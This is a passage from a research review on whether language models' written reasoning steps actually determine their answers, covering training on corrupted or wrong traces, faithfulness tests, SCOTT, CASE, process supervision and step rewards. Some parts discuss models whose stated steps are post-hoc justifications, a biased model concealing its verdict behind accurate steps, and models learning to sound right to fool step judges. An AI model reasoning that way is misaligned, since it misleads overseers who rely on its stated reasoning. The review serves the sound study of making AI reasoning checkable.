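The difference between random digits and shuffled steps is large enough to take seriously, but the smaller differences mean little. Two of the benchmarks are short competitions, and removing 20% of sentences with words like "wait" gave lower accuracy (62.3%) than removing 50% of them (65.9%).

However, the subtitle overstates the case against content. With 70% of digits random, the right digit still appears more often than any other, because 30% of digits are untouched and a random digit is right one time in ten:

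$$P(\text{right digit})=0.3+0.7\times 0.1=0.37 \qquad P(\text{each wrong digit})=0.7\times 0.1=0.07$$

When only some of the digits in the training traces are random, the right digit is still the most frequent, so the model learns to favour it when it writes its own solutions. When every digit is random, all ten are equally likely, so the model learns to write nonsense. Fine-tuning on such traces left it far worse than before. The model evidently needs the content of the traces, though it can average out some random errors in it.

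After training on shuffled steps, the model began more than 92% of its responses with a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively", before it had written anything to reconsider. It also referred to calculations it had never made. *Marco-o1 v2* (Yin, Zhao et al., 2025) describes similar behaviour in small models trained on ordinary long traces. When asked to translate a customer-service greeting from Chinese, one of these models kept proposing and doubting translations and never gave an answer.

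Shuffling the steps disrupts the reasoning as well as the layout, because a step may then rely on a result that the trace hasn't reached yet. "Structure" in this experiment therefore includes the logical connections between steps, which a template with the right headings but the wrong reasoning would lack.

Order matters much less when a model only has to read a trace. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, shuffled the lines of finished traces and had the models that wrote them answer immediately. Accuracy on competition mathematics changed by at most one point, but replacing the trace with random words cut it to below 4%. On programming problems, shuffling lowered accuracy by 2 to 10 points, although the paper claims a drop of less than half a point in every domain. A finished trace usually contains the answer, so the model may only have to find it, whereas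 a model writing its own trace has to work the answer out.

### Training on wrong solutions

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, argue that models mainly learn habits from long reasoning traces, such as breaking a problem down and working through it in order. They had a Qwen model attempt 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each, which produced 22,222 solutions with right answers and 25,778 with wrong ones. They then fine-tuned four models on each set separately. These are the average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks with the standard loss.

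| Model | Before training | Right solutions | Wrong solutions | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.9% | 26.5% | 25.9% | 97% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.1% | 42.8% | 43.2% | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1% | 39.2% | 38.0% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 29.2% | 26.7% | 79% |

Models trained on wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of models trained on right ones and kept 94.7% of the gain, including runs with a second loss function. The results were similar with a different teacher and on tests of science, coding and general knowledge.

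Several other results fit the idea that the models learned habits. Training Qwen3-4B on wrong solutions raised its accuracy on those same problems by 21.5 points, so it can't simply have memorised the wrong answers. Training two larger Qwen models on problems they could already solve at least seven times out of eight helped about as much as training them on 3,000 random problems. The number of different problems also hardly mattered, as many solutions to 500 problems worked about as well as a few solutions to each of 16,000.

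The models could also solve many of the test problems before fine-tuning, though not reliably. Qwen3-4B solved 62.8% of them in at least one of 16 attempts. Training on either set of solutions raised that figure to about 69.5%, a much smaller gain than for single attempts. Training seems mostly to have made the model more consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve.

But a solution with a wrong answer can still be mostly right. One problem asks for the product

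$$\frac{8}{4}\cdot\frac{12}{8}\cdot\frac{16}{12}\cdots\frac{2008}{2004}$$

Nearly all the terms cancel, leaving 2008/4 = 502. Yu and colleagues' example of a wrong solution also uses this cancellation, but it starts one term too late and gets 503/2. A model can still learn the right method from it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many of their wrong solutions are nearly correct, and that their conclusion applies best to isolated mistakes.

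In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of training on solutions with many mistakes rather than isolated ones. They had a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model write solutions full of invented formulas and false lemmas, mixed these with solutions that had correct answers, and fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on the mixtures.

| Training solutions | Accuracy on competition mathematics |
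|---|---|
| None (model before fine-tuning) | 12% |
| Correct answers | 23% |
| Ordinary wrong answers | 19% |
| 25% thoroughly flawed | 18% |
| 50% thoroughly flawed | 14% |
| 100% thoroughly flawed | 8% |

The same teacher wrote all of these solutions, and the student's initial loss was about the same on each set (0.55 to 0.59), so the wording was about equally familiar to the student. Yet training on the flawed solutions made the student less accurate than it was before. This is the best evidence in these experiments that content matters to pretrained models.

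Content also mattered more on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines three or four given numbers to reach a target number. Three models scored 34 to 38% after training on solutions with correct answers, but only 16 to 21% after training on solutions with wrong answers. The models could barely solve these puzzles before training, so they had less knowledge of their own to use.

A solution's final answer is a poor guide to the quality of its content. When Chandra and colleagues read 20 of the large Gemma model's solutions, six of the ten with wrong answers had only minor mistakes, while four of the ten with right answers were fundamentally flawed. Filtering by answer can therefore discard useful traces. *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports better results from training on 1,000 unfiltered traces than on the 421 of them with correct answers, although the larger set would have had an advantage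 because of its size.

Chandra and colleagues also changed the wording while keeping the content. The human-written solutions were correct but had taught the small model less than the large model's solutions had, so the researchers had the large model paraphrase the human ones. Training on the paraphrases raised accuracy from 17% to 20% for the 2-billion-parameter model and from 30% to 37% for the 9-billion-parameter model. The starting loss on the original human solutions was 0.86, and the researchers think paraphrasing helped by bringing the text closer to the model's own style.

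### Corrupted traces followed by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning could repair the damage from bad traces. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (Misra, Vinod and Dai, 2026) tested this on grade-school mathematics with OLMo-2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model. A program put one mistake, such as multiplying instead of dividing, into a correct solution and carried the error through the later steps.

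Misra and colleagues used six types of mistake in either the first or the last equation, and damaged between 10% and 100% of the examples. They also varied whether the trace, the answer or both were wrong. With one undamaged set for comparison, that makes

$$6\times 2\times 10\times 3+1=361$$

training configurations. They counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right.

After fine-tuning alone, the model trained on undamaged solutions scored 43.6%. When every example was damaged, the average score fell to 13.8%, and the worst configuration scored almost zero. Correct traces with wrong answers lowered scores the most, and wrong traces with correct answers lowered them the least. The scores count only the final answer, so a model can do comparatively well even if it was trained to give answers that contradict its own steps.

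Misra and colleagues then trained every model with reinforcement learning on the original problems, rewarding correct answers. Average accuracy returned to about 60% at every level of damage. The worst configuration ended only 1.8 points below the model that started from undamaged solutions.

Despite the paper's title, this shows only that reinforcement learning restored the answers. Misra and colleagues didn't check whether the traces became correct again. In one of the maze experiments, rewarding only the path raised accuracy while valid traces became rarer, so more accurate answers don't guarantee that the reasoning improved.

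Some effects of the earlier training also remained after reinforcement learning. Some models had first been trained on 8 to 256 simple addition problems in the right layout instead of thousands of full solutions. The best of them reached 69.8%, about 9 points above the model first trained on undamaged full solutions. Misra and colleagues suspect that extensive training on full solutions narrows the range of approaches a model uses later.

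Reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning reached only 35.0%. Formatting may explain some of that gap, because the grader accepted answers only in an exact layout that the other models had already been trained on. All of these results come from one small model and one set of problems.

### What a template contributes

Misra and colleagues' addition problems directly test a template, because a program wrote them all in the pattern "The sum of [number] and [number] is [number]." In half of the training sets, the last number was wrong, as in "The sum of 655 and 115 is 26." The wrong sums lowered scores by up to 16.5 points before reinforcement learning, but by at most 1.1 points afterwards. Eight examples with wrong sums were enough to reach 69.3%, and the model kept only the layout of those examples.

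The courier's model could benefit in the same way. It can already compare 7 with 5, so the template may help mainly by getting it to state the weight and the limit before the verdict. Its accuracy would then rise even if it had learned nothing from the slots. Higher accuracy after training on templated explanations therefore isn't evidence that the model uses their content.

A model that learns a form this easily can also overuse it. In Ye and colleagues' tool-use examples, a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way sometimes wrote stock phrases from its training format where they didn't belong.

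A faulty template can still be unsafe even if a model tolerates random errors. The model can average out random mistakes only while the right content is more common than any particular error, but a program's bugs are usually systematic. If the courier's program looks up the wrong limit for freight, every freight explanation will contain the same mistake.

The courier could measure how much the form contributes by training a second model on swapped explanations. Lower accuracy in that model would suggest that the content helps, but it might help only during training, as it did when Wadhwa and colleagues put the rationales after the answer.

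## Does the model's answer depend on the steps it has learned to write?

A rationale written after the answer can't have influenced it. When the steps come first, the answer may or may not depend on them. Researchers test this by changing the steps and checking whether the answer changes too. Deleting one step rarely changes the answer in most large general-purpose models. Replacing all the steps with an argument for a different answer usually changes it, at least in the smaller models that researchers have tested this way.

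### Two routes from question to answer

A question can affect the answer through the steps, or it can affect the answer directly:

$$\text{question}\to\text{steps}\to\text{answer} \qquad\qquad \text{question}\to\text{answer}$$

Ordinary language models always have the direct route, because the question is still in view when the model writes its answer. If $q$ is the question, $r$ the written steps and $a$ the answer, the probability of writing those steps and that answer is

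$$p(r,a\mid q)=p(r\mid q)\;p(a\mid q,r)$$

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, call the process faithful if the question makes no difference once the steps are fixed:

$$p(a\mid q,r)=p(a\mid r)$$

A courier model that meets this condition and has written "7 is more than 5" will add the surcharge even if someone then replaces Brandt's record with Okafor's.

The condition concerns only how the answer depends on the steps, so a model that writes "more" because the sender is Brandt can still meet it. The condition is also too strict for some tasks, such as multiple choice, where a model can't answer "B" without seeing the options.

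### Ten parcels and three tests

Suppose the courier runs three tests on the same ten parcels. In the first, it deletes the comparison ("7 is more than 5"). In the second, it reverses the comparison ("7 is not more than 5"). In the third, it keeps the steps but replaces the record with one that calls for the opposite verdict. The results below are invented.

| Parcels | How the model reaches its verdict | Comparison deleted | Comparison reversed | Record replaced |
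|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Reads the written comparison, but can redo it if it's missing | same | changes | same |
| 5 | Reads the written comparison, and guesses wrongly if it's missing | changes | changes | same |
| 6–8 | Uses only the record | same | same | changes |
| 9 | Compares the written weight and limit itself | same | same | same |
| 10 | Uses only the record, but a gap in the text confuses it | changes | same | changes |
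| Verdicts changed | | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The model used its written steps for six parcels, 1 to 5 and 9. The deletion test identifies only one of them, because the model can usually restore the missing comparison. It also wrongly includes parcel 10. The reversal test identifies five of the six. Replacing the record gives the right count here, but it would undercount the use of steps by a model that detects when the steps describe a different parcel.

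Other common tests have similar gaps.

| Test | Sign that the answer depends on the steps | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after some of the steps | The answer changes | The model may have used the early steps and needed no more |
| Replace the steps with dots | The answer changes | The model may use steps when it has them but manage without them |
| Insert a mistake | The answer changes | A good model may notice the mistake and correct it |
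| Paraphrase the steps | The answer stays the same | The answer also stays the same if the model ignores the steps |

The results of the two tests differ most on easy questions. Before any special training, Wang, Yao and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Easy, which contains school science questions. Replacing the steps with dots changed 4% of the model's answers, while replacing them with an argument for a different answer changed 96%. On LogiQA, which contains harder logic questions, the figures were 40% and 95%. The model could answer most of the science questions without steps, yet it almost always followed steps that argued for a different answer. Neither result shows whether its answers depend on the steps in normal use, when the steps lead to the same answer it would give without them.

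### How rarely a single step matters

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted one sentence at a time from explanations written by 16 models, on up to six tasks. The table shows how often a deletion changed the answer for seven of the models.

| Model | Sentiment of film reviews | Grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 4.8% |
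| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8% | 3.6% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 1.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% | 28.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 39.8% | 91.3% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 87.5% |

Basu and Chakraborty's test doesn't justify their description of the low-scoring models' reasoning as "decorative". The question and all the other steps remained in the context, so a model could restore whatever was missing, as it did for parcels 1 to 4.

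They do try to rule this out. If a model has $k$ separate lines of reasoning and each is enough for the answer, they argue, the share of deletions that matter is at most $1/k$. They conclude that GPT-5.4, at 0.1%, would need at least 1,000 separate ways to judge a film review, which is absurd. But the inequality runs the other way:

$$0.001\le \frac{1}{k}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad k\le 1000$$

Two lines of reasoning would be enough. If either one leads to the answer, deleting a single step from one of them changes nothing.

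The high scores have a different problem because the test would count an unreadable answer as a change. This probably happened often with o4-mini. When it was given a film review and just one of its own steps, it repeated its original answer only 1.6% of the time, whereas guessing between the two possible answers would match about half the time. A similar error had already distorted one of Claude's scores. When Basu and Chakraborty corrected the program that read Claude's answers on news topics, the share of deletions that changed the answer fell from 73% to 3.5%.

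This weakens their main conclusion, that reinforcement learning makes models use the steps they write. Their evidence comes from o4-mini and two DeepSeek models, and DeepSeek trained those two with supervised fine-tuning on R1's traces, without applying reinforcement learning to them directly. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) compared models from the same families and found that adding reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards after supervised fine-tuning can make reasoning less faithful.

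The low scores are more reliable, since unreadable answers could only have raised them. They also fit the idea that the model depends little on its steps when a question is easy. When Basu and Chakraborty wrote reviews with one clear cue, deletions changed Claude's answer 3% of the time. With conflicting cues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story, the figure was 35%.

### What ordinary fine-tuning does

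Fine-tuning can make a model's answer depend less on the steps it writes. In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2025) fine-tuned three models on medical, commonsense or mathematics questions. They then cut off, paraphrased or replaced with dots everything after the first quarter, half or three quarters of the steps. They report that fine-tuning lowered faithfulness, as measured by these tests, on average across four datasets.

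The drop came mainly from the smallest model, Llama-3-8B. After fine-tuning on medical exam or commonsense questions, it kept its answer more often when the rest of the steps were missing. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed little.

Lobo and colleagues trained on answers alone for every dataset except the mathematics one, so their result is mostly not about training on rationales. Training on answers alone rewards going straight from the question to the answer. It also made the written steps worse. When a question described a man with a painful eye, the fine-tuned Llama model wrote in step after step that this was serious and needed immediate attention, and an answer can hardly depend on such steps. The Llama model trained on worked mathematics solutions was more faithful than those trained on answers alone, but the difference in subject could also explain this.

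Training on rationales doesn't reliably make answers depend more on the steps either. As a comparison for their own method, Wang, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned models on faithful explanations, following an earlier study. On ARC-Easy, the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that changed when dots replaced the steps fell from 54% to 2%. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, it fell from 93% to 37%, while accuracy rose from 74.0% to 79.6%. One likely reason is that a model relies less on its steps as it gets better at the questions.

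### A student that learns to give wrong answers

In ordinary rationale distillation, a student model sees only one answer to each question, so it can learn to predict the answer from the question and ignore the rationale. In *SCOTT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to remove this shortcut by pairing the same question with two rationales that lead to different answers.

This works only if each rationale argues for its own answer. Of 100 rationales that GPT-3 had written, 37% didn't justify the answer. Wang and colleagues therefore had their teacher, a 20-billion-parameter model, prefer words that fit the given answer $a$ better than a wrong answer $a'$. At each position it picks the token $t$ with the highest score:

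$$\ln P(t\mid q,a)+\ln\frac{P(t\mid q,a)}{P(t\mid q,a')}$$

Suppose "fruit" has probability 0.3 whichever answer the teacher is given, while "support" has probability 0.1 with the right answer and 0.02 with the wrong one.

- "fruit": $\ln 0.3+\ln 1\approx -1.20$
- "support": $\ln 0.1+\ln 5\approx -0.69$

In one example, the question is whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries. The teacher model originally explained that the back is not a fruit. Under the new rule for choosing words, it picks "support", although "fruit" is three times as likely, and writes that the spine supports the body. Human judges found that 63% of the new rationales supported their answers, compared with 48% of the old ones.

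The teacher also writes a rationale $r'$ for a wrong answer $a'$, and the student trains on both:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log p(r,a\mid q)-\log p(a'\mid q,r')$$

The student learns to give the answer that follows from $r'$, but not to write $r'$ itself. In the courier example, the student would be given Brandt's 7 kg record with the steps "The parcel weighs 3 kg. The limit is 5 kg. 3 is not more than 5", and would have to answer that the surcharge does not apply.

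After this training, the students' rationales helped another model predict their answers more, and replacing half the words in a rationale at random lowered the students' accuracy more. The same replacement lowered the accuracy of a student trained on human-written rationales by only about one percentage point on a set of commonsense questions, so its answers depended little on what it wrote. The extra training left accuracy about the same. Larger students were more accurate but less faithful, which again suggests that models rely less on steps when they can answer without them.

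A keyword at the start marks each example as factual or counterfactual, so the student could learn to follow the rationale only when it sees the counterfactual keyword and otherwise keep using the shortcut. The students' greater sensitivity to damaged rationales suggests that they didn't rely entirely on this strategy.

### Altered steps, misleading questions and missing questions

CASE extends the idea by altering the question as well as the steps. Wang, Yao and colleagues built four sets of training examples, which would look like this for Brandt's parcel.

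| Set | Question | Steps | Answer | What the model learns to write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7 kg, limit 5 kg | 7 is more than 5 | applies | steps and answer |
| Altered steps | 7 kg, limit 5 kg | 3 is not more than 5 | does not apply | answer |
| Biased question | 7 kg, limit 5 kg, "A professor believes there is no surcharge" | 7 is more than 5 | applies | answer |
| Empty question | (nothing) | 7 is more than 5 | applies | answer |

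CASE also changes how the trained model answers. A language model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens, and CASE sets attention to the question to zero when the model writes its answer. The model can still read the question while it writes its steps. On multiple-choice tasks, the options stay visible. On yes-or-no tasks, CASE hides only 80% of the question's tokens, because otherwise the model might not know which statement to judge.

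Wang, Yao and colleagues tested training and masking separately on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and four question sets. The table shows their results averaged over the twelve combinations of model and question set.

| | Before | Training only | Masking only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers changed when dots replaced the steps | 51% | 34% | 68% | 72% |
| Answers changed when the steps argued for another answer | 85% | 98% | 89% | 93% |
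| Answers changed when a different question replaced the original | 32% | 17% | 17% | 13% |
| Overall faithfulness score (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy | 70.3% | 74.9% | 69.4% | 74.9% |

The training taught the models to follow the steps when the steps conflict with the question, as the models in the training examples do. It didn't make them need the steps, since replacing the steps with dots changed fewer answers than it did before training. The overall score, which also includes a test that cuts the steps short, rose in only five of the twelve combinations with training alone.

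Masking accounts for most of the gain, and part of that follows directly from the design. If the answer can't draw on the question and dots have replaced the steps, the model has little but the options to go on, so its answers are bound to change often, whatever it has learned. The design also explains part of the headline result that CASE beats the best competing method by 37% on average, because none of the competing methods hides the question.

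CASE did not reduce accuracy on average, because the training made up for the small loss from masking. On the harder ARC questions, though, masking alone lowered a distilled DeepSeek model's accuracy from 72.8% to 66.6%. The full method also took about 45% longer per question than the original model. On yes-or-no questions, the full method made two of the three models more sensitive to a replaced question, and Llama's share of changed answers rose from 38% to 48%.

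Even a full mask doesn't close the direct route, because the model reads the question while writing its steps, and its internal activity at those positions can carry a verdict that the text doesn't contain. The decide-first model could pass along its early verdict this way. Wang, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that such information remains.

Another version deletes the question before the model answers, which forces the model to work from the visible text. Llama's accuracy on ARC-Easy fell only from 94.4% to 93.8%, so the visible steps were nearly always enough. This version looks better for a human reader, although its overall faithfulness score was much lower (0.37 instead of 0.65). Part of that low score is puzzling, because replacing the question changed 20% of the answers even though the model could no longer see it. The test result must therefore also reflect something else, such as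 changed options or randomness in the model's word choice.

### Tying each step to the steps that support it

Training can also target the links between steps. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, had a model write solutions and kept those with correct answers. A strong language model then identified which earlier steps each step depends on. In the courier's template, the comparison depends on the weight and the limit, and the verdict depends only on the comparison.

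For each step $s_i$, they combine two predictions:

$$(1-\alpha)\log p(s_i\mid q,\text{all earlier steps})+\alpha\log p(s_i\mid q,\text{supporting steps})$$

The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The second, weighted by $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, rewards the model for predicting each step from its stated support alone. Before training, one version also removes steps that don't lead to the answer.

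Liu and colleagues measure the share of the model's dependence on earlier steps that falls on steps other than the supporting ones. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics, ordinary fine-tuning raised this share from 17.3% to 19.8%. Adding the second term lowered it only to 19.7%, with a standard error of about 0.6 points. Removing unneeded steps as well lowered it to 18.3%, still higher than before training. All three trained models solved 78 to 79% of the problems, compared with 75.7% before training.

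The method also allows the model to answer directly from the question, because the question appears in both terms. A courier model that gets the verdict straight from the record could still predict "applies" accurately when given both the record and the comparison, without using the comparison.

### What a higher score can mean

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, asked what models learn when trained for a high faithfulness score. They sampled several explanations per question and scored each with one faithfulness test. They then trained the model either to reproduce the highest-scoring explanation or to prefer it over the lowest-scoring one, and scored the trained model on the other tests.

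Training for one step-editing test improved the score on another in 96 of 144 comparisons, so the tests overlap but aren't interchangeable. Training for the inserted-mistake test lowered the paraphrase score in 8 of 12 cases, perhaps because a model does well on the inserted-mistake test by changing its answer and on the paraphrase test by keeping it.

One test changes the model instead of the text. It weakens the knowledge behind one step in the model's weights and checks whether the answer changes. Training for this test improved scores on the other tests in 47 of 55 comparisons, which was more consistent than training for a test that edits the text. Four of the other tests edit the steps. The fifth edits nothing and checks whether the same words in the question matter for the explanation and for the answer. Weakening the model's knowledge can show that the answer depends on a step even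 if the model could restore that step from memory after a text edit, but it misses knowledge that the model used without writing it down. The test also suits mathematics badly, because weakening a number or an operator can disrupt many unrelated calculations.

Sun and colleagues read the explanations that had improved most and found that gains shared by several editing tests came mostly from better agreement between reasoning and answer. On a question about a good strategy to improve health, a Qwen model correctly chose a spa trip but wrote that a spa might not improve general health. After training, it chose the spa trip again and wrote that rest is good for health.

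The new explanation is more useful to a reader, but it doesn't show that the model reached its answer differently. A model that chose its answer first and then wrote a better justification for it would show the same improvement. Training on templated explanations would probably produce much of this improvement automatically, because the program that writes them always gives a verdict that agrees with the comparison.

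Training a model to reproduce good explanations also helped less (an average gain of 0.013) than training it to prefer them over bad ones (0.020). Both gains are small, since most of the scales run from −1 to 1. Ordinary training on templated explanations is the less effective kind, because the model sees only examples to copy.

### Faithful or merely obedient?

SCOTT and CASE both train a model to accept steps it could recognise as wrong. If Brandt's record gives 7 kg but the steps give 3 kg, the model has to follow the steps and drop the surcharge. A critic could call this obedience. In normal use, the model writes its own steps, and its willingness to follow someone else's does not show why it wrote its own.

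The best reply is that some hidden errors become visible when a model's answer depends on its written steps. Suppose a model is biased against Brandt, but its verdict depends only on those steps. To add a surcharge to Brandt's 3 kg parcel, it has to write a false weight, a false limit or "3 is more than 5", and a simple program could catch any of these by checking the text against the record and the tariff. A model whose verdict doesn't depend on its steps could write them all correctly and still add the surcharge.

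This reply works well for templated explanations because their slots are easy to check. It is weaker for free-form reasoning, where a biased model can select true facts that favour one verdict. A model whose answer depends on the steps it writes could then reach a biased verdict even if every step is accurate.

A model also doesn't have to follow every step it writes to be faithful. A model that points out and corrects an error in its steps gives a better account of its answer than one that follows the error. Han and colleagues partly allow for this in *RFEval*. They insert flawed reasoning at the start of a model's trace and accept a change of position if the model identifies the flaw. By their measure, 49.7% of outputs from 12 open-weight models were unfaithful, mostly because the reasoning, explanation and answer were inconsistent with one another.

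But their definition of faithfulness also requires the inserted text to change the model's answer or the position it argues for. A model that identifies the flaw in the text and returns to its original reasoning and answer therefore counts as consistent but not faithful. That seems wrong, because the model has evaluated the inserted steps and reported its evaluation accurately.

SCOTT and CASE give a model no practice at this. In their altered examples, the answer comes immediately after the misleading steps, with no correction in between. The courier's program could easily also write examples in which a wrong weight is followed by "The record says 7 kg, not 3 kg", a corrected comparison and the right verdict. A model trained on both kinds might learn to follow its steps when they match the record and to correct them openly when they don't.

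## Does checking or rewarding each step tie the explanation to the answer?

SCOTT and CASE train a model to follow its steps, whether or not the steps are true. *Process supervision* instead gives feedback on whether each step is correct, while *outcome supervision* gives feedback only on the final answer. Step feedback makes written derivations more reliable, but a model can still write a correct derivation and reach its answer in another way. Some newer methods therefore try to strengthen the link between the reasoning and the answer directly.

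### Early results

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of supervision on grade-school mathematics with a 70-billion-parameter model. Some versions learned only from whether their answers were right, much as STaR does. Others imitated complete human solutions, which counts as process supervision because the training text specifies every step. Each version attempted every problem 96 times, and either a majority vote or a *reward model*, a second model that scores solutions, chose among the attempts. Human raters then checked the steps behind 200 correct answers from each version.

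| Training | Method of choosing | Wrong answers | Correct answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers only | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

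The two kinds of training led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but models trained only on right answers wrote more wrong steps before reaching a correct answer. The step figures are rough because the raters often disagreed. The 12.4% figure would be 2.1% if both raters had to find a mistake, and 22.8% if one was enough.

Uesato and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on answer labels reduced wrong steps almost as much as one trained on human step labels. Its scores agreed better with the step labels than with the answer labels it had learned from. The researchers warn that this may be specific to their dataset.

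Step labels made more difference in a larger experiment at OpenAI. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected 800,000 human labels on solutions to competition mathematics problems and used them to train a reward model based on GPT-4 (*Let's Verify Step by Step*, 2023). The model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and a solution's score is the product of these probabilities. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, but if one of them drops to 0.2, the score falls to 0.17.

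The solution that the reward model scored highest was correct for 78.2% of the test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, its top choice was correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on answers. The two reward models were trained on different data, but step labels also did better in a smaller comparison that used the same solutions for both.

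Lightman and colleagues did not use these scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. Choosing the model's best solution gives a reader better text but can't change how the model reaches its answers. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* suggested that the method might make models more capable and better aligned, but said it was unknown whether the results would hold outside mathematics.

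### What a step label certifies

Uesato and colleagues asked raters to find the first step that either stated something incorrect or had to be undone to reach the right solution. In Lightman and colleagues' study, raters labelled a step positive if it was correct and reasonable. Raters can make either judgement from the problem and the text alone, so the labels show whether a step is valid but not whether the model relied on it.

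All three courier models would get full marks for Brandt's 7 kg parcel. The shortcut model would lose marks on a light Brandt parcel, but the decide-first model would not.

### Step rewards in 2026

Human step labels are expensive, so developers also use automated judges and sampled continuations, as *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) explains. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, credits a method called Math-Shepherd with pioneering the use of continuations. A model continues the solution $N$ times from a given step, and the step's score depends on how often it reaches the right answer:

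$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{continuations that reach the right answer}}{N}$$

If 7 of 8 continuations after "The parcel weighs 7 kg" end in the right verdict, the step scores 0.875, even though nobody has checked the weight. Suppose the step instead wrongly said that Brandt's parcel weighs 3 kg. The step-using model would usually go on to the wrong verdict, so the step would get a low score. The decide-first model would ignore the false weight and still reach the right verdict, so the step would get a score of 1. These scores are therefore least reliable when the model that writes the continuations doesn't use the written steps.

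*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that automatic step labels can be worse than those from people or language-model judges, but that keeping only labels that agree can help. It also describes PRIME, which derives step rewards from answer labels without a separate labelling stage.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical step reward from a learned judge as $r_t=\log q_t$, where $q_t$ is the judge's probability that step $t$ is correct. It warns that if the judge rewards steps that merely look plausible, the model may learn to sound right while becoming less reliable. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes a method for code that limits this risk by rewarding good reasoning only when the finished program is correct.

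Formal checks are harder to game than learned judges. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned judge with a program that checks whether each step meets a stated specification. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses the proof checker Lean to label steps, then trains a reward model on those labels to judge proofs written in ordinary language. Many tasks don't allow such checks. *FaithMed* (2026) instead scores each step of a medical search agent against a rubric that includes how well the agent appraises and applies the evidence it finds.

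The slots in a templated explanation are easy to check, so no model could earn a reward for a plausible but false weight. But a model that decides on its answer before writing the explanation would still earn every reward.

### Putting the verdict into the rationale's internal states

Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, tried to create the missing link inside the model. Each of their training texts contains an input, a rationale in ordinary language and a *claim*, which is a short statement that a program can check. In the courier example, these would be the parcel record, the explanation and a tag such as "surcharge: yes", which the tariff program could verify.

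As a model processes text, it computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Ananthula and Kumarappan average the hidden states $h_i$ over the tokens $S$ of the rationale. A simple classifier $g$, the *consistency head*, then has to predict the checker's verdict from that average:

$$\hat y=g\Big(\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}h_i\Big)$$

They add its errors to the training loss:

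$$L=L_{\text{text}}+\lambda_{\text{claim}}L_{\text{claim}}+\lambda_{\text{cons}}L_{\text{cons}}$$

The first term is the ordinary next-token loss, and the second applies to the claim when it needs separate training. The third trains the head and the model together, so the model learns to represent the verdict while it processes the rationale.

A verdict is *decodable* if a classifier can read it from a model's hidden states, but the model may not use it. Ananthula and Kumarappan therefore propose a graded series of tests.

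| Test | Question | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Claim accuracy | Is the claim right? | The rationale may be an afterthought |
| Head accuracy | Can the head read the verdict from the rationale's states? | The model may not use those states |
| Swap | Does the prediction follow a different rationale? | The head may only recognise the template |
| Controls | Does the effect disappear with random labels or the wrong part of the text? | The states may still have no influence |
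| Patching | Does replacing the states change the claim? | The words may still be wrong |
| Reading the prose | Does the rationale describe the right case? | The words may have had no influence |

The synthetic experiments used tiny two-layer models and eight situations, each with its own rationales and claim. In one run, the templates for different situations shared about half their words. The ordinary model got every claim right, but the head read the correct claim from its rationale states only 4.69% of the time. With the added loss, the figure was 100%.

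That contrast is less informative than it looks, because guessing among eight claims would be right 12.5% of the time. The ordinary model's head was probably never trained, as in the Lean and Go experiments below, and an untrained head can't show what the states contain. The ordinary model's rationale states must have carried information about the claim, because its written claims followed swapped rationales 100% of the time in this run.

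Patching gives better evidence because it doesn't depend on the head. In a separate run with more training data, Ananthula and Kumarappan took the hidden states of a rationale from one example and inserted them at the same positions in another. The claim switched to match the inserted states in 73 to 89% of 64 pairs for models trained with the added loss, compared with 31% for the ordinary model. Patching worked only after the first of the two layers, because after the second no later layer could carry the change to the claim.

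The added loss thus made claims depend more on the model's activity during the rationale. But as with CASE's mask, that activity could encode a verdict that the model reached early and that the rationale's words don't express.

### What the consistency head reads

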